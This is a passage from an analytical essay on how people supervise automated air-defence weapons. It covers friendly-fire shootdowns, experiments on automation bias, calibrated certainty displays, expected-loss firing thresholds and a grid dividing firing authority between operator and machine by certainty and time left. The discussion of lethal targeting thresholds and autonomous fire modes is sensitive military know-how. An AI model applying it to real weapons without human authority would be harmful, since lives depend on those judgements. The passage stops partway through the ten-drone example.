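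These apparently independent sources may have had a single point of failure. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, argues in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that friend-or-foe replies, Link 16 positions and electronic warfare reports all got stuck in the same piece of software. He also claims that one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that the report never got through. His account rests on unnamed sources and predates the release of the official findings.

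The captain, not the automation, decided to fire. The automation supplied, or failed to supply, the identifications he relied on. The investigation found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. It judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

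People outside the ship could also intervene. Under the Navy's practice of command by negation, a subordinate commander acts without asking and a superior can cancel the action. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second missile. The two missiles were only about a minute apart, so someone would have had to understand the first shot and get an order through in that time.

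The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only organisational causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. These failures were real, as *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. But the summary leaves out the faulty equipment, so someone who read only the summary would miss how little reliable information the crew had.

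The case also shows a limit to the advice to return a weapon to ask mode when its friend-or-foe link fails. The crew must then decide whether to fire, and they have just lost the same link. The change makes friendly aircraft safer only if the crew know about the failure and have another way to identify aircraft, such as a landing schedule or a radio operator who can call the carrier.

The friendly-fire cases of 2026 provide less evidence about automation because investigators have published so little. On 1 March, US Eastern time, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missiles fired from the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti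 F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. If a fighter was responsible, a pilot probably made the decision, and the case resembles *Vincennes* more than Patriot. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

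On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. The incident followed drone and missile attacks. Neither 2026 case can yet be used as evidence for or against automatic fire.

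### Experiments on people who watch machines

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but investigators cannot rerun them with a different crew or without the computer. Psychologists can make similar comparisons in a laboratory.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, fades quickly. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did no better in the rest of the two-hour session. An operator's watch usually lasts much longer than half an hour, though the work is more varied than watching a blank clock.

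Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges for problems. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the gauges always were. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted them.

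On a ship, the first kind of error would mean missing a real attack because the computer raised no alarm. The second would mean firing at a friendly jet because the computer misidentified it as a missile. The students had independent information in both situations but often did not look at it.

In a related simulator study of 1998, airline pilots missed about 55% of the events that their automation failed to report, though professionals might be expected to do better than students at a computer, who risk nothing. When the system gave a false warning of an engine fire, all the pilots who responded to it shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown, much as the *Vincennes* crew reported a descent that did not happen.

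Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and let them change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results do not give an error rate for missile crews. They suggest that a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting of an algorithm than they would be with no training.

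People can be swayed by a machine's advice even when that advice is random. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether briefly shown images contained enemies or civilians and whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The images were deliberately ambiguous, and a real operator would most want a second opinion in ambiguous cases.

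Workload makes monitoring worse. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer watched for engine faults. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%, apparently because they never learned to stop watching it. People who only had to monitor did well in both conditions. A missile operator who also has to answer radios, track helicopters and write reports is therefore likely to supervise much worse than one with nothing else to do.

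Time pressure tends to increase reliance on a machine. Stephen Rice and David Keller found in 2009 that people searching images under time pressure agreed more often with an automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was reliable. Such reliance is sensible in a saturation attack, when the machine is right about nearly every target, but it becomes dangerous when a single friendly aircraft appears among the missiles, because the operator then has the least reason to stop and check.

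Operators have too little to do for most of a watch and too much during an attack. Cowen and Williams attribute complacency to long stable periods, monotony and fatigue, and recommend regular practice with simulated critical events. Such practice could help with boredom, but it cannot reduce the number of tracks that arrive in an attack.

### Whether anyone can do the job

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has given operators "minimal but impossibly complex roles". As armed forces passed more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it. They now do only a small part of the work, but they must follow a system faster than themselves, detect its rare mistakes and overrule it within seconds. Bode and Watts believe this unintentionally sets operators up to fail.

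They also see a political consequence. Each new system gives people the same reduced role as the last, so armed forces come to treat that role as normal without ever deciding that it is acceptable. Diplomats may then agree on a treaty that demands meaningful human control when the phrase has already lost its meaning in everyday practice. Hawley describes something similar in the Pentagon. American systems had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and in his experience officials thought "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement.

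The evidence for the thesis is good on how supervision fails, since the 2003 inquiries, Hawley's assessment and the laboratory studies all point to the same weaknesses. It is much weaker on how often supervision fails, because Bode and Watts chose their four detailed cases from systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Cases chosen this way cannot show that effective supervision is impossible.

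Supporters of these systems can point to the attacks they have stopped. By the time *Gettysburg* fired on the Super Hornets, Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and other assets more than 200 times in little over a year, according to a chart in the investigation. They had not hit an American warship. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to destroy a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 m/s, the missile would have reached the ship in little more than five seconds.

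This record strongly supports having the weapons, but it is weaker evidence for having people supervise them. When the target is a missile, an automatic gun gets the same result whether its operator is attentive or absent. Supervision helps when operators rightly prevent a shot, but those cases leave no wreckage and may never be reported. The 200 attempts also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because some of the attacks did not require the Navy to fire.

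Patriot's record in 2003 is too small to give a reliable rate of engagements against friendly aircraft. Hawley counts two among 11 engagements, or 18%, but the long-run proportion could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2% and 52%, even assuming later wars would resemble that one. The 18% figure is alarming for a weapon that operated among thousands of friendly flights, but it cannot be applied to Trophy or to a ship's gun far from any air route.

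Hawley would keep automatic air defence. He accepts that operators cannot handle a large ballistic missile attack one target at a time, and he warns that people who distrust the system may interfere so much that it cannot function. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust it, to train for years on difficult cases, and to work in units that expect failure. His models are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people do complex and dangerous work with few accidents.

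Experiments give this programme partial support. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught participants about automation bias. The participants then followed an automated aid's wrong recommendations less often, but were no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. This suggests that such training might help air defence crews avoid friendly fire, but not help them notice attacks the system has missed. In another experiment, the researchers also reduced the bias by making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

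The Army's experience is less encouraging. After 2003 it told crews that Patriot could be wrong, taught them to question its classifications and added oversight to the firing decision. By 2017, according to Hawley, training was still too short, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. In operational tests, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script. The Army's modest changes were insufficient, but the longer training Hawley recommends might still work, because the Army had not tried it.

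Adding a second operator may not reduce errors, since the same 2000 study found that two-person crews made as many as people working alone. Two people looking at the same display tend to make the same mistake. The Patriot crew's friend-or-foe query had a similar weakness because it repeated the computer's own test. A second operator is more useful with different information from the first. On a ship like *Gettysburg*, one operator could keep a list of friendly aircraft still in the air, confirm each landing with the carrier by voice, and have the authority to call a halt without first persuading the captain.

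Such an operator would need at least a few seconds to recognise a jet on the list, so the arrangement suits a cruiser's long-range missiles better than its close-range gun. Each mistaken halt would also give a real missile time to come closer, and during a saturation attack the ship may be able to risk only a few.

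## Showing the operator how certain the machine is

In 2003 the Patriot screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such a symbol looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak, so an operator cannot tell which tracks deserve a second look. One remedy is to show the probability that the label is right, but this helps only if the figure is accurate and the operator knows how to use it.

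### What the figure means

Suppose a computer labels every track hostile or friendly. A *hit* is a hostile track that it labels hostile, and a *miss* is a hostile track that it labels friendly. A *false alarm* is a friendly track that it labels hostile. A manufacturer might advertise a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, but operators need to know the chance that a track labelled hostile really is hostile. That chance depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all tracks that are hostile.

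In a heavy attack, 900 of 1,000 tracks may be hostile. The computer correctly labels 891 of them and wrongly labels one of the 100 friendly tracks hostile, so a hostile label is right 99.9% of the time. On a quieter day, perhaps 100 of 10,000 tracks are hostile. The computer correctly labels 99 of them but also labels 99 of the 9,900 friendly tracks hostile, so a hostile label is right only half the time, even though the computer has not changed.

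A certainty figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the label is right. Of the tracks shown as 90% hostile, for example, nine in ten should be hostile. Testers can check this by counting how many of the tracks shown at about 90% were in fact hostile. If only 140 of 200 were, the display is overconfident at that level. Calibration is not enough, however. If one track in ten is hostile, a display that showed 10% for every track would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not separate hostile tracks from friendly ones.

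A display that is well calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose developers tune it on exercises in which half the tracks are hostile, and it shows 90% for a certain kind of track. Such tracks were therefore nine times as common among hostile aircraft as among friendly ones. Near an airport where one track in a hundred is hostile, the odds that such a track is hostile are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

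Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, works through a larger example for an American missile defence organisation. It uses invented performance figures for four imperfect sources: a friend-or-foe query, a visual sighting, a sensor that recognises aircraft types and a shared data network. Multiplying the figures shows that if all four sources point to an enemy as strongly as they can, the combination is 270 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If there are nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, the probability that the target is hostile is then 97%. If there are 99, which Ralston says could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the probability is only 73%.

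Adding sources helps, even if they are mediocre. When Ralston adds three more sources to the example and sets the system to catch half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft it declares hostile falls from about 1% to 0.2%. But the multiplication is valid only if the sources fail independently. On *Gettysburg*, several sources may have depended on the same software, so one fault could have been counted as several pieces of evidence.

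People also interpret the screen using their own base rates. *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so their base rate for friendly jets was zero. Under that assumption, an unknown aircraft looks hostile however good the display is. Showing the assumption itself, for example as a count of friendly aircraft still in the air, would help someone notice the mistake.

### Unfamiliar objects

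A learned classifier can show 97% confidence for an object unlike anything in its training data. It typically computes a score for each category it was trained on, then scales the scores to add up to 100%. If its categories are missile, drone and aircraft, it divides the 100% among those three even when the object is a weather balloon. A high percentage means that one category scored much higher than the others, but the object may belong to none of them.

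In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues showed mathematically that a common type of neural network is almost always highly confident about inputs far enough from its training examples. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, note that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that no training set fully covers. In a 2026 example from ARI, a naval officer sees a 94% confidence score for an approaching attack craft. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the training data included that class of hull from that angle. If it did not, the score may mean very little.

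Adjusting the scores afterwards is a common way to improve calibration, but the adjustment is only as good as the data it is based on. An enemy who introduces a new drone can suddenly make last month's calibration useless. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people have to keep revising how far they rely on an AI system as its performance changes or conflicts with other information. An operator can do that only if the screen shows that performance has changed.

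One solution is to check separately how closely an object resembles the training data, and to withhold the percentage if the resemblance is poor. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, instead includes in the calculation the possibility that the object is something not on the list. The result for the balloon might be 40% missile, 10% aircraft and 50% unassigned, which is much more useful than 80% missile.

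Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, want machines to communicate their limits when those limits matter. They contrast this with demonstrating good performance in a few restricted cases and covering the rest in a terms-of-use document. Their approach seems right for weapons, since an operator with eight seconds left has no time to consult a manual. But a novelty check, which flags unfamiliar inputs, is itself a kind of classifier, and an enemy can try to build a drone that passes it.

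### How certain is certain enough

Even a perfectly calibrated 70% does not settle whether to fire. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile. If the crew fire, they make a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrong shot). If they hold fire, the expected cost is p × C(missed threat). Firing is the better choice when holding fire would cost more:

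p × C(missed threat) > (1 − p) × C(wrong shot)

Rearranging this gives the firing threshold:

p > C(wrong shot) ÷ [C(wrong shot) + C(missed threat)]

Suppose a slow object near a base is either an attack drone that would kill three people or a commuter plane carrying 30. A wrong shot would kill ten times as many people as a missed threat, so the threshold for firing is a 10/11, or 0.91, probability that the object is a drone. Now suppose a fast object near a ship is either a missile that would kill 20 sailors or a friendly jet with a crew of two. Here a wrong shot would kill a tenth as many people as a missed threat, so the threshold falls to 1/11, or 0.09.

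Suppose there were eleven such tracks, each with a 1 in 11 chance of being a missile. On average, firing at all of them would destroy ten friendly jets and kill 20 aircrew, while holding fire would let one missile kill 20 sailors. The formula behind the low threshold treats these outcomes as equal, but many people would not.

The formula also assumes that every shot hits and that nothing else would stop the missile. If another layer of defence would stop four missiles in five, the expected harm from a missed threat falls to a fifth, and the threshold in the ship example rises from 0.09 to 0.33. The formula further assumes that the crew must choose now. With 20 seconds left, it is often better to query the track again. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, so a low threshold does not justify skipping a check that the crew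 have time to make.

Ralston allows for waiting by using five labels from an identification system under development for Aegis: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend and friend. Generally, only "hostile" leads directly to engagement. With the costs in the example, a track must have at least a 90% probability of being hostile to get that label. When nine aircraft in ten are friendly, the system labels only 13% of hostile aircraft "hostile" and another 65% "unknown-assume enemy". It wrongly labels 0.06% of friendly aircraft "hostile". When 99 in 100 are friendly, it never labels anything "hostile", because even the strongest evidence raises the probability to only 73%.

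The threshold also works only if the displayed probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose firing on a non-hostile track is given a loss of 10 and holding fire on a hostile one a loss of 1, which puts the threshold at 0.91. If the display shows 95% for tracks that are hostile only 70% of the time, a crew that follows it will fire. The expected loss from firing is 0.3 × 10 = 3, about four times the 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from holding fire.

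Ralston regards the losses assigned to each outcome as subjective judgements by command authorities, which depend on factors such as the attacker's payload and the political consequences of shooting down a friend. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe a prototype built for a German air defence control centre around 2000, which followed a draft NATO standard. For each combination of circumstances, such as the alert state and the target's position, someone prepares a table of the loss that would follow from each decision if the target were friendly, hostile or neutral. The computer weights these losses by the probability of each identity and recommends the decision with the lowest expected loss.

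Preparing the table in advance is right, because nobody can weigh 30 passengers against three soldiers in five seconds. A senior commander should set the table's values with legal advice and political approval, and near an airport the civil aviation authority should also have a say. If the manufacturer supplies default values, the commander needs to see and sign them, so that an engineer who has never visited the base doesn't decide how much risk to airliners is acceptable to protect it.

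Any rule for firing implies a ratio between the harm of shooting at something that isn't hostile and the harm of failing to shoot at something that is, even if no one has written it down. A crew who fire at anything more likely hostile than not are treating the two mistakes as equally bad. An officer may find it indecent to put numbers on lives, but an unwritten ratio tends to shift toward avoiding whichever mistake gets people into trouble. The Pentagon's one-sided records of the "risk of inaction" could therefore lower the threshold for firing without anyone choosing to lower it.

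### From a plain alarm to a grade

A plain alarm is either on or off, so its designer has to choose a single threshold for triggering it. A lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. A *graded certainty display* instead shows the machine's level of certainty, in steps or on a scale.

In the earlier example, where one track in a hundred was hostile, a plain alarm sounded for 99 hostile tracks and 99 friendly ones. An operator whose alarms are false half the time soon stops hurrying, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The computer already had a score for each track, but the plain alarm did not show it. If the computer used those scores to divide the same alarms into strong and weak ones, the strong alarms might cover 80 hostile tracks and 9 friendly ones, and the weak alarms 19 hostile and 90 friendly. A strong alarm would then be right 90% of the time and a weak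 one 17% of the time.

The division also creates a new danger, because operators who learned to ignore weak alarms would ignore 19 of the 99 hostile tracks that the computer found.

*Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested graded alarms on people doing two tasks at once. Their main task was to track a moving target. They also watched four numbers and decided whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, while an automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was through colours or synthetic speech. The study found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

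Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and plain alarms in 2014, again while participants worked on a second task. People trusted the graded alarms more, followed them more often and did better on both tasks. In some conditions they could also check an alarm against the raw data. This improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but with the plain alarm it worsened their performance on the other task, presumably because they could not tell which alarms were worth checking. This matters for air defence, where an operator can seldom check everything.

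Adding alert levels does not always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. Three levels of alert were no better than two. A graded alert is useful if people would act differently at each level, but a pilot who has to look at the traffic display anyway may not.

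### Confidence that changes from case to case

An operator who knows that a system is right 95% of the time still does not know whether its current advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether it helps to show operators a continually updated measure of the system's confidence. Thirty flying instructors dealt with icing on a simulated aircraft, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Half of them knew only the computer's overall reliability, while the rest also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. The pilots with the confidence display had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their response when it was not working.

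This experiment is the most encouraging, because the pilots had to act under pressure and their mistakes had visible consequences in the simulator. But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice can often feel the aircraft handling worse and try something else. A missile crew may not learn of its mistake until it has destroyed the target.

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated aid for deciding whether to shoot. The aid queries a target's transponder and reports either a friend or "unknown", so a friendly soldier with a broken transponder is also reported as "unknown". The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people used the reliability information better when the display combined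 it with the target's identity than when it appeared separately. An operator should therefore be able to see the label and its reliability in the same part of the screen.

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, found that uncertain cues changed people's threshold for shooting without making them better at telling friend from foe. Moving the threshold can still save lives if the old one was wrong. But it reduces one kind of mistake, shooting friends or failing to shoot foes, by increasing the other, and somebody should decide beforehand which tradeoff they want.

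Gardony and colleagues recently tested the idea in virtual reality with 36 US soldiers. The soldiers saw a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. In some rounds, a threat estimate appeared above the figure, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, and the dots to work best, because people often understand "eight in ten" better than a percentage. They analysed data from 29 soldiers after exclusions and found little evidence that either display reduced errors overall.

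The displays did change how the soldiers made mistakes. With a clear camouflage pattern, the soldiers were normally cautious about calling a figure an enemy, which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. When the figure started far away, that caution disappeared with either display. Of the soldiers' "enemy" calls on such figures, 18% were wrong without an estimate and 33% were wrong with the dots, although the margins of error overlap. The experimenters had programmed the estimate to become more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it most when it was least reliable. A programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second, so it was impossible to judge whether the displays saved time.

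Operators who take account of a machine's confidence may still not make better decisions. In a 2020 study, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict others' incomes with the help of an AI system. When people were shown the system's confidence, they followed it more when it was confident and less when it was not, but their predictions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the machine lacks. In air defence, a doubtful grade is useful to an operator who can call the carrier and ask whether a jet is still in the air. For an operator who can only keep looking at the same track, the grade just makes it more obvious that the choice is difficult.

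None of these experiments tested a trained air defence crew monitoring dozens of tracks. They support using graded displays to direct attention, but they do not show that crews would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft.

### What to put on the screen

The US directive requires weapon interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators". In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) warns that designers may take this to mean that interfaces should be simple. A simple screen can hide how complicated a situation is.

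Puscas is also sceptical of bare percentages. If a display shows an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, the operator still has to work out whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% might be. The same figure could be shown as 13% uncertainty, which may feel different. A commander can deal with part of this objection by using the firing threshold to settle beforehand whether 87% is enough. The display can then show where a track stands relative to the threshold and leave the exact number for later review.

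This suggests showing certainty in a few steps, one for each action the operator might take. If the choices are to let a shot go ahead, stop it or look for more evidence, three steps are enough. The boundaries between steps need some slack so that a track does not jump back and forth. In the soldiers' experiment, the estimate changed ten times a second and the display rounded it to the nearest 10%, so an estimate hovering around 75% would have flickered between seven and eight dots.

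Where the operator has time to think, labels such as "hostile, strong evidence" and "hostile, weak evidence" are safer for the steps than "fire", "check" and "hold". An operator can follow an instruction faster than a description, but Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found in a 2001 experiment on aircraft icing that when the computer was wrong, displays that told pilots what to do hurt their performance more than displays that described the problem.

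Colour is quick to read, but air defence screens already use many colours to show identity. NATO's standard symbols are red for hostile, blue for friendly, green for neutral and yellow for unknown, so a red mark for high certainty beside a blue symbol would look like a contradiction. Shape is a better choice. For instance, a ring around the symbol could fill as certainty grows. Blurring would make doubtful tracks the hardest to see, although people find it the most intuitive sign of uncertainty, according to research that Gardony and colleagues cite.

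*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two further designs for a soldier's digital map. One puts a label beside the target, and the other uses a dot that shows more information when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps the map uncluttered, but hovering takes time, so this design suits a planner at headquarters better than a gun's operator.

The operator also needs to know why the machine is uncertain, because different reasons call for different actions. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* distinguishes four problems that a single percentage would hide. The examples and responses below show how a crew might use these distinctions.

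| Reason for doubt | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | The radar has followed the object for only a second | Wait for more measurements, if there is time |
| Unclear match | Two tracks cross, and a friendly reply could belong to either | Query both again once they separate |
| Conflicting evidence | The object flies like a missile but sends a friendly reply | Ask the pilot or controller by radio |
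| Unknown type | The object fits none of the computer's categories | Disregard the percentage and find another source |

The display should also list the evidence that the score already includes. A short note such as "no friend-or-foe reply" beside the label might have kept the Patriot crew from counting the Tornado's missing reply twice.

An operator can probably use only a few words of explanation during an attack. Puscas warns that explanations can increase workload in combat and persuade people to trust a machine when they should check it. A fluent paragraph explaining why the machine classified a track as a missile might therefore be worse than no explanation.

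Beside the reason, the operator needs to see how many seconds are left in which an order to stop or fire will still have an effect. This may be much less than the time to impact. The age of the data matters too. ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made combat identification much less effective. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km in that time.

Finally, the display has to show what happens if nobody acts. "Fires in 6 s" and "holds unless approved" could describe the same track at the same grade in different modes, and an operator who confuses them may kill someone by waiting. A similar confusion about the mode led to Patriot's shot at the F/A-18. Whether the grade should determine who acts is a separate question from what the display should show.

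### Before, during and after an attack

No display can help a tank crew during the flight of a rocket that arrives in a third of a second. Even when an operator has several seconds to decide, reading a grade takes up some of that time. The soldiers in virtual reality took 3.3 s on average to judge a single figure, and an air defence operator may have ten tracks to judge.

The grade can save more time than it takes if it lets the operator skip most of the tracks. The ten drones leave the operator 20 s, enough for five decisions at 4 s each. If seven have a strong grade and three a weak one, the operator can examine the three in 12 s, but nobody examines the other seven. If each of those seven is hostile with a probability of 94%, and the errors are independent, there is a 35% chance that at least one is not hostile, compared with 6% for a single track.

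A grade may also anchor the operator. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even when the number is irrelevant, and an operator who sees "94%" first may look for evidence that fits. Anchoring adds to the automation bias that a plain label already produces. One countermeasure is to have operators make their own judgement before the grade appears. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, though people liked those designs least. An operator has time for this when facing a single slow drone, but hardly any when facing a missile.

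Grades are easier to use before an attack, when a commander is choosing the mode. Test runs on real traffic show how many tracks receive each grade. Suppose that in two weeks 5,600 aircraft pass the base beside the airport, and 28 of them, or two a day, receive a grade above the firing threshold. A commander who sees this has a strong reason to keep the gun in ask mode while flights continue. The share of tracks in the middle grade indicates how many decisions an operator would face in an attack. Even a system as fast as Trophy could provide these figures.

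After an attack, reviewers can compare the grades with what the objects turned out to be. The weapon has to record what the operator saw at each moment, because the computer may calculate a much higher or lower grade a second later. Reviewers also need many cases. If 18 of 20 tracks graded 90% were hostile, the true share could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 94%.

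Most units will never see 200 real attacks at one grade, so they would have to pool their records with other units that use the same software. They would also have to include the tracks that nobody fired at. Reviewers can easily identify an aircraft that landed safely, but the wreckage of a small drone may be at the bottom of the sea. If they count an object as hostile just because the crew shot it down, each mistaken shootdown will make the display seem better calibrated.

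## Dividing authority between person and machine by certainty and time

A certainty grade can also determine who decides whether to fire. Under *graduated authority*, the machine fires on its own, fires unless a person vetoes the shot, fires only if a person approves, or holds fire. The choice depends on how certain it is that an object is hostile and how many seconds remain for an order to take effect.

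Under graduated authority, people write the rules before the attack, and those rules can treat two drones in the same swarm differently. A fixed mode is less flexible because a commander sets it in advance for a whole type of target. A gun in ask mode for drones needs the operator's approval to fire on each one, whether it is 20 s away or 2 s. A graded display gives the operator more information but does not change who decides.

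### The grid

The grid below combines the three time classes with three bands of certainty. The percentages are illustrative and assume that the machine's certainty estimates are calibrated. They suit a base whose commander considers a wrong shot three times as harmful as a missed threat, which puts the firing threshold at 75%.

| Certainty that the object is hostile | Under 3 s left | 3 to 10 s left | Over 10 s left |
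|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 90%) | Fires alone | Fires unless vetoed | Asks, except in a saturation attack |
| Middle (60 to 90%) | Fires alone above 75%, otherwise holds | Asks | Asks |
| Low (below 60%, or an unknown type) | Disputed | Holds unless a person orders the shot | Holds while the crew look for more evidence |

When certainty is high and less than 3 s remain, nobody has time to help, and even at 90% certainty, holding fire is expected to do three times as much harm as firing. With 3 to 10 s, an operator who has information the machine lacks can veto the shot. If the operator does nothing, the gun will still probably hit a real threat.

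When more than 10 s remain, the machine requests the operator's approval to fire, even though it is probably right about the target. This has little downside when there is only one drone, and it keeps the operator in practice. In a saturation attack, requesting approval for every object would let some through, so the machine switches to firing at the high-certainty ones unless the operator vetoes it.

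The middle band lies around the firing threshold, where firing wrongly and holding fire wrongly have about the same expected harm. One fact from a person can therefore change the decision, so the machine should request input whenever someone has time to answer. In the last 3 seconds no one has time, so the machine applies the threshold itself.

When the crew is unsure what an object is and has plenty of time, it can query the object again or call an air traffic controller. With 3 to 10 seconds, it probably can't do either, but someone who already knows what the object is can still order the shot.

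When certainty is low and under 3 s remain, both holding fire and firing are defensible. The case for holding fire is that the object may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and nobody has time to correct the machine. Even at 60% certainty, firing carries twice the expected harm of holding. The case for firing is that the percentage is unreliable if the machine has never seen such an object before. A new enemy missile could easily fall into this category, and a gun that always held fire in such cases would let it through. A warship's threshold for firing may also be far below 75% if a missile would kill many more people than a wrong shot.

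Holding fire is the better default wherever friendly or civilian aircraft may be present. A commander could allow firing for a limited period in a sector that people have confirmed is empty of such aircraft. That confirmation would then justify the shot, because the machine's score cannot.

### When nobody answers

An object moves from right to left across the grid as it approaches. Suppose the machine is highly certain about a drone 20 s away and asks for approval, but the operator is busy. With 10 s left, the machine will fire unless someone vetoes the shot, and with 3 s left, nobody can realistically stop it. A request for approval can therefore lead to a shot that no one approved.

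A recent Dutch design for naval patrols by uncrewed boats has the same feature. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "human-approved" setting for safety-critical actions, in which the system acts after a person approves or a visible countdown runs out. That label would be misleading on a weapon, because an operator who lets the countdown expire may not have been watching it.

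An operator's refusal should therefore count for more than silence. If the operator refuses to fire on an object, the machine should hold fire on it until a person changes the decision. For some targets, the division of authority should also stay fixed. Van Tuijn and colleagues let users lock critical tasks to human approval before a mission, so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) uses "working agreements", in which the user sets upper and lower bounds on the automation in advance. At the base beside the airport, such an agreement would keep crewed aircraft in hold mode regardless of the time left or the machine's score.

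### Ten drones and one gun

In the earlier example, the operator had 20 s to respond to ten drones, and each decision took 4 s. Suppose all ten are hostile, but the machine is highly certain about only seven and has doubts about the other three. The gun needs 2 s to destroy each drone.

If the operator must approve every target, at 4 s each, the gun destroys four drones and the fifth approval comes too late. If the gun always fires automatically, it can destroy all ten in 20 s, but it fires at the three doubtful ones without anyone looking at them.

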